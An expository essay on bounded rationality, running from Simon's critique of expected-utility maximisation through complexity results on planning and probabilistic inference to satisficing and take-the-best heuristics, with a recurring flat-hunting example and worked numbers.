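# Bounded rationality: why real agents use different ways of thinking in different circumstances

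## The ideal decision-maker and the limits of real ones

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, with limited knowledge, time and computing power. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows every option, foresees what each will lead to and picks the best. Simon introduced the term in 1957 and defined it in a dictionary entry, *Rationality, bounded* (2008), as rational choice that takes account of the chooser's limits in knowledge and computational capacity. Any person, animal, firm or machine with such limits is a bounded agent.

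### What the ideal procedure requires

Take a person looking for a flat to rent. An ideal decision-maker would start with a list of every flat she could take, along with the option of staying where she is. For each one she would write down every way things could turn out: the landlord renews the lease or sells up, the neighbours are quiet or noisy, her job stays put or moves across town. She would give each outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome would be for her. Then she would choose the action a* with the highest expected utility:

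a* = argmax over a in A of Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

A is the set of actions open to her, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if she takes action a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. Σ adds up the products over all outcomes, and "argmax" selects the action with the largest sum. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the same rule, with an integral in place of the sum, as part of the classic notion of rationality that underlies most rational models of the mind.

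Suppose the first flat is worth 80 to her if the landlord renews and 20 if he sells, and she puts the chance of renewal at 70%. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. A duller flat with a secure lease, worth 65 whatever happens, has a higher expected utility, even though the first flat would probably turn out better.

The case for averaging in this way rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out its three conditions on an agent's preferences among prospects, which are lists of consequences with their probabilities. First, the agent must be able to rank any two prospects, and her rankings must not run in a circle. Second, if she ranks one prospect above a second and the second above a third, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to her as the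 middle one. Third, mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse her preference between them. If she meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that she prefers one prospect to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The theorem describes the pattern of her preferences but gives no method for working them out.

The work is trivial with two flats and two outcomes, but it grows quickly. If twenty things about a flat could each go one of two ways, there are 2²⁰ combinations for each flat, a little over a million, so 200 flats would require about 210 million probabilities.

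Nor does the renter make only one choice. What she does today changes what she can do tomorrow: if she turns a flat down, someone else takes it, and if she pays a deposit she has less money for the next. To describe this, theorists speak of states and actions. A state is everything about the situation at one moment that bears on what comes next, such as the flats now on offer, her savings and the days left on her old lease. An action (view, apply, wait, sign) leads to a new state, usually with some chance involved. Drawn on paper, the possibilities form a tree. The present state is at the root, a branch leaves it for each action, each branch splits again for each thing that might happen, and every new state sprouts actions of its own. The value of a state is then the value of the best action in it:

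V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here s is the present state, s′ is a possible next state, and the value of a state at the end of the tree is its utility. An agent that evaluates the whole tree this way and takes the action with the highest expected utility is doing optimal planning.

Suppose a renter sees one flat a day for three days and must accept or reject each on the spot. Each flat is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and if she rejects the first two she has to take the third. She can find the best rule by working backwards from the last day. The third flat is worth 50 on average, so on the second day she should accept anything above 50. Half the time she will accept the second flat, which will then average 75, and half the time she will fall back on the third, which averages 50. Rejecting the first flat is worth the average of these, 62.5, so on the first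 day she should accept only a flat that scores above that. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon derived the same rule for a person selling a house, whose lowest acceptable price on any day should equal what he can expect to get by holding out. Simon added that to set this price the seller needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of all later offers.

The three-day search is easy because the only thing that carries over from one day to the next is that she is still looking. Much more carries over in a real search. With five possible actions at each step and four possible results of each, a ten-step plan has 20¹⁰ paths, about ten trillion. Proofs from computer science bear on whether a cleverer method could always avoid checking every path.

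### Simon's objection

Simon complained in 1955 that economists had built a theory of choice around an agent that could do all this. He listed the theory's requirements. The chooser must be able to attach a definite pay-off to every outcome, so she must know exactly what the outcomes are, and nothing unforeseen can happen. She must be able to rank all the pay-offs on one scale, although rent, daylight and the length of a commute have no obvious common measure. She must also have definite probabilities. Without probabilities, a cautious chooser can follow the max-min rule, taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she still has to list every option and find the worst outcome of each.

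Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He conceded that he was relying on common experience, and that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind. His 1955 argument therefore mainly shifted the burden of proof to those who claimed that people do perform them. He also saw that people learn some of their preferences only by living with the results of their choices, a difficulty that no amount of calculation removes. The renter may not know how much street noise bothers her until she has slept above a street.

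Even Leonard Savage, who founded Bayesian decision theory, in which the agent supplies her own probabilities, restricted it to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the restriction with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. A choice between two lottery tickets is a small world, while the flat search, with its unlisted flats and unknown neighbours, is a large one. Binmore (2017) recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. Many later Bayesians have nevertheless treated the theory as the rational way to choose everywhere.

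Simon set out his own proposal in the 1955 paper and another a year later. As Lieder and Griffiths summarise it, a rational way of deciding must suit both the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the role of the environment with birds. Where insects crowd the plants and few are in flight, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that catches them in the air. In the same way, a renter in a town full of similar vacancies loses little by satisficing, that is, by taking the first flat that meets a set standard. She can lose a lot by doing this where flats differ widely and good ones are rare, unless she sets the standard with care.

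Simon pointed out that some of what a theory treats as the environment may lie inside the organism itself. An animal's top speed, for example, restricts what it can do just as a river does. He thought that limits on computation could enter the definition of a rational choice in the same way.

### Four kinds of limit

"Limited" covers several different shortages, and what relieves one may do nothing for another.

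The renter lacks information when she does not know a fact and could not work it out however long she thought. For example, she does not know which flats will become available next month, and she can find out only by going to look, asking, or waiting.

A shortage of computing power remains a limit even when the decision-maker has all the facts. Chess players know the rules and see the whole board, but Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He tried a selective search on two such positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position instead of the best move, and needed to examine fewer than 100 variations. Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave a purer example: a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. She already has all the information, since the digit follows from the definition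 of π, so expected-utility theory requires her to work it out even if the prize isn't worth the effort. Savage wondered whether the theory could be amended to account for the effort of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would end in paradox, but could not show it.

Real agents face the same limit in keeping their beliefs consistent. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered an agent with only 140 independent beliefs. These can be true or false in 2¹⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.4 × 10⁴², and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* estimates that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. The estimate assumes brute-force checking, so it rules out only that method.

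Time limits what an agent can do with its computing power. The renter could compare two leases clause by clause over a weekend, but not if another applicant will sign this afternoon. Even without a deadline, thinking uses hours and effort that she could spend on something else. The statistician I. J. Good made this point about the rules of rational behaviour in 1952.

Finally, memory limits how much she can consider at once. George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 work suggests that it may hold as few as four. People can hold more by chunking, or grouping items into meaningful units. Eight words, for example, are easier to keep in mind as four phrases such as "yellow dog" and "city park". Long-term memory also changes what it stores. When Frederic Bartlett had British readers retell a Canadian folk tale in 1932, their versions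 grew shorter over time and many of them turned its canoes into boats. By the fifth viewing, the renter may well remember one flat's kitchen as belonging to another. A notebook would help her avoid this mistake, but she would still have to compare the flats herself, without knowing what next month's will be like.

### The right choice and the sensible process

If nobody can carry out the ideal procedure, it is unclear what it should mean to call a choice rational. Simon addressed this in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) by distinguishing two meanings of the word. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals under given conditions. Once the goals are fixed, whether a choice meets this standard depends only on the environment, not on the chooser's mind. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation,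 so this standard applies to the process of choosing rather than the choice itself.

Simon's example of the first kind was finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. Given the prices and contents of the foods, standard methods find the answer, which is the same for everybody. He contrasted this with the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Comparing every route would find the shortest, but as the number of cities grows, there are too many routes for any computer to check. For such problems, Simon argued, a useful theory of rationality has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

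Judging a decision by its result can give a different verdict from judging it by how it was made. A renter who compares a dozen flats and checks the landlord's record, but still ends up beside a building site that nobody had announced, has chosen badly by the first standard and well by the second. Someone who signs for the first flat she sees, on a whim, may happen to get the best one in town.

Simon also discussed an experiment in which the standards lead to different judgments. Subjects see a random sequence of two symbols, one of which makes up 70% of it, and earn a reward each time they correctly predict the next symbol. They would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed the common symbol, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and end up guessing each symbol about as often as it appears, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The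 guesses are substantively wrong, but the process behind them is harder to condemn, since looking for patterns is useful in most settings outside a laboratory, where no experimenter has deliberately removed them.

Defenders of the ideal have two replies to Simon. The economist Milton Friedman held that a theory needs only to predict what people do, so it is enough if they behave as if they maximised utility. But such a theory doesn't explain how people manage to do so, which was Simon's question. The other reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that the ideal works like a frictionless plane in physics, as a simple case to understand first and a standard for real agents to approach. That seems right as far as it goes, since expected utility can serve as a standard for judging choices even if nobody can compute it in full. The problem is the advice to approach it.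 Physicists later add friction to their models, while many philosophers treat their ideal results as final. And a renter who carries out a random tenth of the ideal calculation may well choose worse than one who skips it and inspects three flats properly.

This critique leads to two claims. The first is that no single ideal procedure is feasible, because optimal planning would serve for every decision but no bounded agent can carry it out in general. Support for this claim is largely mathematical. The second is that people vary how they think, relying on habit or a rule of thumb for some decisions and planning carefully for others, such as signing a lease, and that they do so efficiently, getting good decisions for the effort they put in. Lieder and Griffiths build their models of the mind on this assumption, and only experiments can show how far it holds. The second claim does not follow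 from the first, because an agent that cannot reach the ideal may also waste the resources it has. Simon acknowledged in 1955 that organisms may not use the best shortcuts, even among those simple enough for them to carry out.

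## Why exact optimal planning is out of reach

Each extra step of looking ahead multiplies the work of planning. An agent that has b possible actions at every step and looks d steps ahead must examine b^d courses of action, even in a world without chance. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in an ordinary position, so take b = 30 and a computer that examines a billion lines of play per second:

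| Steps ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | about a week |
| 15 | 1.4 × 10²² | about 450,000 years |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | about 10¹³ years |

Twenty steps would take about 800 times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times as fast could plan only two steps further in the same time, since 30² is 900. A quantum computer could do better, because Lov Grover showed in 1996 that such a machine can search N possibilities in about √N operations. At best, this doubles the planning depth, so forty steps would still take as many operations as twenty do now.

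Cleverer methods help more. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same state, so an agent can work out that state's value once, store it and reuse it. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed this method, called dynamic programming, in the 1950s, and the renter used it when she worked backwards from the third day. The amount of computation then depends on the number of states instead of the number of paths. With S states, A actions and H steps, it takes at most about H × A × S² operations. For 1,000 states, 30 actions and 20 steps, that is 600 million operations, which a computer can do in less than a second.

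States multiply too. Suppose the renter keeps track of which of 40 flats are still free, which of the 40 landlords have replied, and 20 yes-or-no facts about her job, savings and lease. These 100 facts make 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Listing them at a billion per second would take 4 × 10¹³ years, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the list. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Most of these states will never arise, and many differ in ways that don't matter to her. But complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, gives reasons to doubt that any method could always skip the irrelevant ones.

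### How to measure the difficulty of a problem

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with n, the length of the problem's description. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. On a machine a thousand times as fast, a method that takes n³ steps can solve problems ten times as long in the same time, but a method that takes 2ⁿ steps can solve only problems where n is about 10 larger.

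P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can I visit these 30 flats on a round trip of under 40 kilometres?" is in NP because a suitable route is itself the proof, and a computer can check it by adding up the distances. Finding such a route may be much harder than checking one.

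A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Theorists prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to rewrite any instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. They often start from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Such a proof is stronger evidence of difficulty than a failure to find a fast method, since one may still be found later. As MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts, mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime was in NP, but three researchers in Kanpur did not prove that it was in P until 2002.

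PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of them involve deciding whether an agent can guarantee success by choosing each action in response to what has happened so far. There may be no short proof that it can, since the plan has to cover every possible sequence of events. The hardest problems in this class, called PSPACE-complete, are at least as hard as anything in NP. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no program can answer every instance of them correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such problems exist, and a standard example is determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

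### Whether P equals NP

NP-hard problems are intractable only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the question as unsolved in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* Most computer scientists expect the classes to differ. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they do at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% in the autumn, then raised it a point after AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture.

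The earlier drop followed another result from the same two companies, whose systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. According to that hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), as Aaronson (2026) reported in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*. This is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, because the divisor √log n grows so slowly that it does not even double as n goes from 100 to a million. Anthropic's paper states that the result implies nothing about solving formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*. Older writers, including some psychologists, took NP-hardness to mean exponential time, which was always too strong. If P and NP differ, NP-hard problems need more than polynomial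 time, which is enough for the argument about planning.

Even a proof that P equals NP might not make exact optimal planning practical. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) cautions that such a proof may not provide a method fast enough to use. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as polynomial, but it would need about 10³⁰ steps for an input of length two.

### What the theorems cover

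In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis published the central results on planning for problems that come with a complete list of states. When the agent always knows which state it is in, dynamic programming and other methods can solve the problem in polynomial time. But they proved that the problem is among the hardest in P, so dividing the work among many processors would probably not speed it up much.

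"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states. People and programs rarely start from a list of states. They describe a situation by its facts, and the list of states is exponentially longer than that description. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning from such a description is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result and the agent can see everything. In 1997, Michael Littman added chance and studied the problem of deciding whether a good enough plan exists. He found that it is PSPACE-complete if the plan is limited to a polynomial number of steps, and EXPTIME-complete if the plan may be of any length. Some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the version with no length limit has none either, whether or not P equals NP.

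Partial observation makes planning hard even when there are few states. The renter cannot see whether a landlord means to sell and has to judge from signs, such as a surveyor at the door, so her best action can depend on everything she has observed. If each step can bring any of ten observations, there are 10¹⁰ possible histories after ten steps, and a full plan has an action for each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is no greater than the number of states. They also showed that, in general, it is most likely impossible for an agent to do the hard computation beforehand, even with unlimited time, and then act quickly from a compact set of stored results.

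In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon removed the time limit and proved it undecidable whether a partially observed problem has a plan, however long, whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. A program can try longer and longer plans and will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, there is no general way to determine that the search should stop. This theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it matters less to a bounded agent than the PSPACE result, because real agents have limited time to act. It also matters much less when later rewards count for less. If each step's reward counts for 5% less than the one before, everything after the 200th step makes up less than 0.004% of the greatest possible total, so an agent can ignore it and still come very close to the optimum. The remaining calculation is finite but may be enormous.

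An agent that sees only part of its world also has to work out what its observations imply, which is itself hard. Statisticians often represent beliefs as a probabilistic network, in which each variable depends on a few others. For example, the surveyor's visit depends on whether the landlord is selling, which depends on his debts. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. The proof works by turning any 3-SAT problem into a network. A fair coin sets each of the n variables to true or false. Each condition has a node that is true when the condition holds, and a final node is true when they all hold. The probability that the final node is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when a solution exists. A fast way to compute that probability would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

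Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended this to approximation in 1993. Suppose a fast method could estimate any probability, given some evidence, with an error of less than ½. We could use it on the same network to estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that all the conditions hold. If the variable has the same value in every solution, that probability is 0 or 1, so the estimate falls on the correct side of ½. Setting the variable to true if the estimate is above ½, and to false otherwise, therefore leaves at least one solution if there were any. After setting each variable this way in turn, we can check whether the final assignment meets the conditions. So guaranteeing even estimates this crude is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the evidence. Without any, simulating the network 10,000 times and counting how often something happens will usually give its probability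 to within a percentage point or so.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) state in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that no general polynomial-time procedure selects the action with the highest expected utility in every situation, as the classical ideal of rationality requires.

### From worst cases to real minds

If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but a person may never meet the instances that her own method can't handle. Some very large instances of hard problems have been solved exactly. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, an instance of the travelling-salesman problem. By June, as Eurasia Review recounts, researchers had proved that no other tour could be shorter by as much as a hundredth of 1%. In May 2004 they proved that none was shorter at all, after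 computations that would have kept a single machine busy for about 85 years. A driver could have used Helsgaun's route without waiting fourteen months for proof that it was the best.

Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits people expected from P = NP. This claim concerns what works in practice and is compatible with all the theorems.

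Restricting the structure of a probabilistic network can make exact inference easy, and theorists know a good deal about which restrictions work. If the links form a tree, with only one path between any two variables, inference takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables. In other networks, the time grows exponentially with treewidth, a measure of how tangled the links are. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 5, inference takes on the order of 1,000 × 2⁶, or 64,000, operations, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of the variables. Inference may therefore be easy for people if their beliefs have a simple enough structure, but whether they do is an empirical question.

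Approximation also helps in some cases, and for certain problems we now know exactly how close it can efficiently get. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a standard polynomial-time method guarantees about 87.8% of the greatest possible number. OpenAI's proofs of October 2026, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, show that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. Aaronson notes that the conjecture implies similar limits for many optimisation problems.

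In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng introduced a planning method that samples a few possible results of each action instead of considering them all. The time it takes to choose a nearly optimal action does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. The method therefore escapes the curse of dimensionality when an agent needs to look only a few steps ahead, but becomes impractical when the agent must look twenty steps ahead.

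The theorems also describe how the required computation grows as problems become arbitrarily large, whereas people face problems of limited size. Concluding that a person cannot plan optimally in some part of her life requires assuming that the problems there are large, that they lack structure she could exploit, and that a nearly optimal plan does not count. These assumptions are plausible for a search through hundreds of flats over several months, but they do not all hold for a choice between two flats.

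### The "as if" defence

Some theorists accept that optimal choice is intractable but deny that this counts against their models. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who explain thought and behaviour as optimal responses to the environment, compare the mind to a bird's wing. Aerodynamics explains the wing's shape, even though the bird does no aerodynamic calculations. Similarly, they argue, people can behave as if they had calculated the optimal choice without having done so. Friedman made a similar argument in defence of economics.

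Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) reply in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that this depends on what "as if" means. They consider five readings and find that none removes the difficulty.

The hardness results apply to every algorithm, whatever it runs on, so they hold even if the brain's calculation is unconscious or spread across a network of neurons. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that even quantum computers have no known way to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. The brain might instead reach the optimal answer by a physical process that is not a computation. People have made similar claims about folding proteins and about soap films, which are supposed to find the shortest network connecting a set of points, but none of these claims has held up.

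Van Rooij and colleagues argue that evolution or learning could not have worked out every answer in advance for people to look up. They grant that a complete table of answers would get round the problem, but people understand sentences and handle situations that neither they nor their ancestors ever met, and no table could contain them all. The 1987 result on advance computation supports their argument because it covers compact stores of every kind, not only tables. Rich and colleagues argue that finding a good set of shortcuts is itself intractable. If so, supposing that evolution supplied shortcuts instead of answers does not help either.

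Most defenders probably mean, more loosely, that people use heuristics and get results close to the optimum. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object that the theory then contains two incompatible claims, because the heuristic and the optimal rule predict different choices on at least some problems. If people follow the heuristic, then the heuristic describes their behaviour and the optimal rule does not.

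Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham use an argument from the computer scientist Uwe Schöning against the idea that the exceptions are too rare to matter. Suppose a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem failed in only a finite number of cases. One could store the right answers to those cases in a table, check the table first, and run the heuristic on everything else. This method would be fast and exact, which is impossible if P and NP differ. Every fast heuristic for such a problem must therefore fail in infinitely many cases. The argument is valid, but all the failures might occur in problems too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and those wouldn't matter to an economist who wants to predict what people will pay for a flat.

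The fifth reading adds a guarantee that people's choices never fall far short of the optimum. Dagum and Luby's theorem shows that theorists cannot simply assume such a guarantee. Van Rooij and colleagues consider problems that have one the exception, and they place the burden of proof on the theorist who claims one.

Their own proposal keeps a modest version of "as if". A mind might solve a restricted version of an intractable problem, much as a bird flies well in ordinary weather but not in every possible storm. Within the normal range of situations, the mind's choices would match those of an optimal planner, but outside that range they would have to differ. Friedman's defence still holds in this form, but the theorist has to say which situations are normal, show that the restricted problem is tractable, and accept that unusual cases could refute the theory.

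## Stopping at good enough and deciding on few cues

A renter who cannot work out the best course of action can still satisfice, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard, which psychologists call an aspiration level. Simon introduced the word in 1956. In the basic version, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) summarise it in *Satisficing*, the renter changes her standard if no flat has met it after a certain time, and then keeps searching.

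She never has to list all the flats, and she only has to judge whether each one passes, not by how much. Simon also allowed several standards at once, such as a rent below 900 a month, a commute below 40 minutes and a window that faces south. With separate standards, she doesn't have to decide how much extra rent more daylight is worth.

Satisficing can still be intractable, because meeting a demanding standard can be as hard as finding the optimum. For example, finding any round trip of under 40 kilometres through 30 flats is an instance of an NP-hard problem. Satisficing saves computation only when acceptable options are common enough, or easy enough to recognise, that a short search will find one.

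### How high to set the standard

Suppose the renter scores flats from 0 to 1, every score is equally likely, and each viewing costs her c on the same scale, in time and fares. Unlike in the three-day search, she has no deadline. If her standard is V, the next flat beats it with probability 1 − V, and by (1 − V)/2 on average, so the expected gain from one more viewing is (1 − V)²/2. The best standard is the one at which this gain equals the cost:

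(1 − V)²/2 = c, so V = 1 − √(2c)

With c = 0.02, the standard is 0.8. One flat in five passes, so she expects to make five viewings at a total cost of 0.10. The flats that pass average 0.9, which leaves her with 0.8 after subtracting that cost. As in the three-day search, the best standard equals what she can expect to get by searching further.

If she viewed 20 flats and took the best, it would average about 0.95, but the viewings would cost 0.40 and leave her with 0.55. The best fixed number of viewings is six, which leaves her with 0.74, because she incurs the cost of all six even when the second flat is already excellent. In *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, Ferguson and Klass (2010) give the rule for any known distribution with a finite variance, which is to stop at the first value above V*, the level at which the expected excess over V* from one more observation equals the cost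 of that observation.

The result is not very sensitive to the exact standard, provided that it isn't too high:

| Standard | Expected viewings | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.58 |
| 0.98 | 50 | −0.01 |

Simon's satisficing does not require computing such a threshold, because that takes knowledge choosers generally lack. Someone new to a town, for example, doesn't know how the quality of flats is distributed or what each viewing will cost her. Simon's house seller lacks the same kind of knowledge. He starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations".

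A rough rule of this sort can do well. Suppose the renter starts with a standard of 0.95 and lowers it by 0.05 after every flat she rejects. In the town described above, she will view about five flats and end up with a net value of 0.76, close to the 0.80 she could get with full knowledge. In a town where no flat scores above 0.7, she would search for ever if she kept to a fixed standard of 0.8. With the falling standard, she finds a flat after about ten viewings and nets 0.38, compared with 0.53 for a renter who knew the local distribution.

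Simon expected standards to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He said people can also respond to failure by looking for more options. A persistent renter who finds nothing suitable in one district tries the next before she lowers her standard.

She can also base her standard on the flats she sees. Suppose she will see 100 flats in random order, can only rank them against each other, cannot go back to one she has turned down, and wants the greatest chance of getting the best one. Artinger and colleagues cite the classic solution, which is to reject the first 37 and then take the next flat that is better than all of them. If she wants a good flat on average instead, she should start accepting sooner.

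There is some evidence that people search in this way. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016) found that nearly all the used-car dealers they studied started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers held each price for less time where there were more people and more competitors, which makes sense because it takes less time there to tell that a price is too high. This suggests that dealers adapt their rule to the local market, though not that their intervals are the best possible. In a laboratory experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin (2011), people had to do sums to find what each option was worth. They switched to better options as they found them and stopped once they found one worth more than a certain amount.

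### Deciding on one good reason

Satisficing limits how many options the renter examines, while other heuristics limit how many facts she uses about each one. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two options scores higher on something the chooser cannot observe directly. The chooser relies on cues, observable facts that tend to go with a higher or lower score. The validity of a cue is R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of past comparisons in which it favoured the right option and the wrong option.

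Take-the-best starts with the most valid cue. If the two options differ on that cue, the chooser picks the option it favours and ignores the remaining cues. If they do not differ, she moves to the next most valid cue, and if she runs out of cues, she guesses.

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, apply this to homelessness in American cities, using data published in 1987. A 1 in the table marks the value of a cue that goes with more homelessness, and the cues run from most to least valid:

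| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

We need only the first row to compare Los Angeles with Chicago. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so the heuristic correctly picks Los Angeles. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so we move on to the vacancy rate, which correctly favours Chicago. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the last cue, which also gives the right answer. But rent control wrongly favours New York over Chicago. Its validity is 0.90, so it gives the wrong answer in one in ten of the comparisons it decides.

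Counting all the cues, a method called tallying or Dawes's rule, would not have prevented this mistake, since New York has five and Chicago has four. Tallying counts every cue equally. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, weights each cue based on how well it predicted past cases and how much it overlaps with the other cues, then adds up the weighted cues.

### Simple rules against regression

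In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these methods on 20 sets of real data, which included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and drop-out rates at Chicago high schools. The sets contained between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The researchers used part of each set to find the order or the weights of the cues, then tested the methods on objects that had played no part in this. They also tried a heuristic called minimalist, which works like take-the-best but looks at the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report the averages:

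| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data (fitting) | Correct on new data (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best of the four methods on the data used to set its weights, as expected, since it is designed to fit that data closely. On new data it lost nine points and fell behind both take-the-best and tallying. Take-the-best lost only four points, although it used less than a third of the cues.

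The margins are small, and regression was not the most accurate method available. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a further test on the same 20 problems, in which a Bayesian network that needed days of computing predicted better than take-the-best by up to three percentage points on average. Czerlinski and her colleagues had also reduced each numerical cue to "above the median" or "below the median", so regression could not use the finer detail.

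Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, later ran a larger comparison, using 63 data sets and leaving numerical cues as they were. After training on half the objects, logistic regression, which weighs all the cues, predicted 74.7% of comparisons correctly. Take-the-best nearly matched it at 74.3%, followed by a single cue at 73.4% and tallying at 72.5%. When the methods had only a handful of past comparisons to learn from, tallying generally did best.

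### Why less information can predict better

Suppose two agencies let flats in the renter's town. The first agency's flats have an average quality of 0.55 and the second's 0.45, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. She does not know these averages and wants to estimate them from the flats she has seen. She can average each agency's flats separately or use one average for all of them.

The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

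expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far off the method's estimates would be on average if she repeated it on many different samples. Variance is how much those estimates would change from one sample to the next. Separate averages have no bias, and their variance is 0.3²/n after n flats from each agency. The pooled average has a bias of 0.05 for each agency, but it uses twice as many flats, so it has half the variance.

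| Flats seen from each agency | Error of separate averages | Error of pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0138 |
| 18 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 40 | 0.0023 | 0.0036 |

With four flats from each, she does better to ignore a real difference between the agencies. With 40, she does better to use it.

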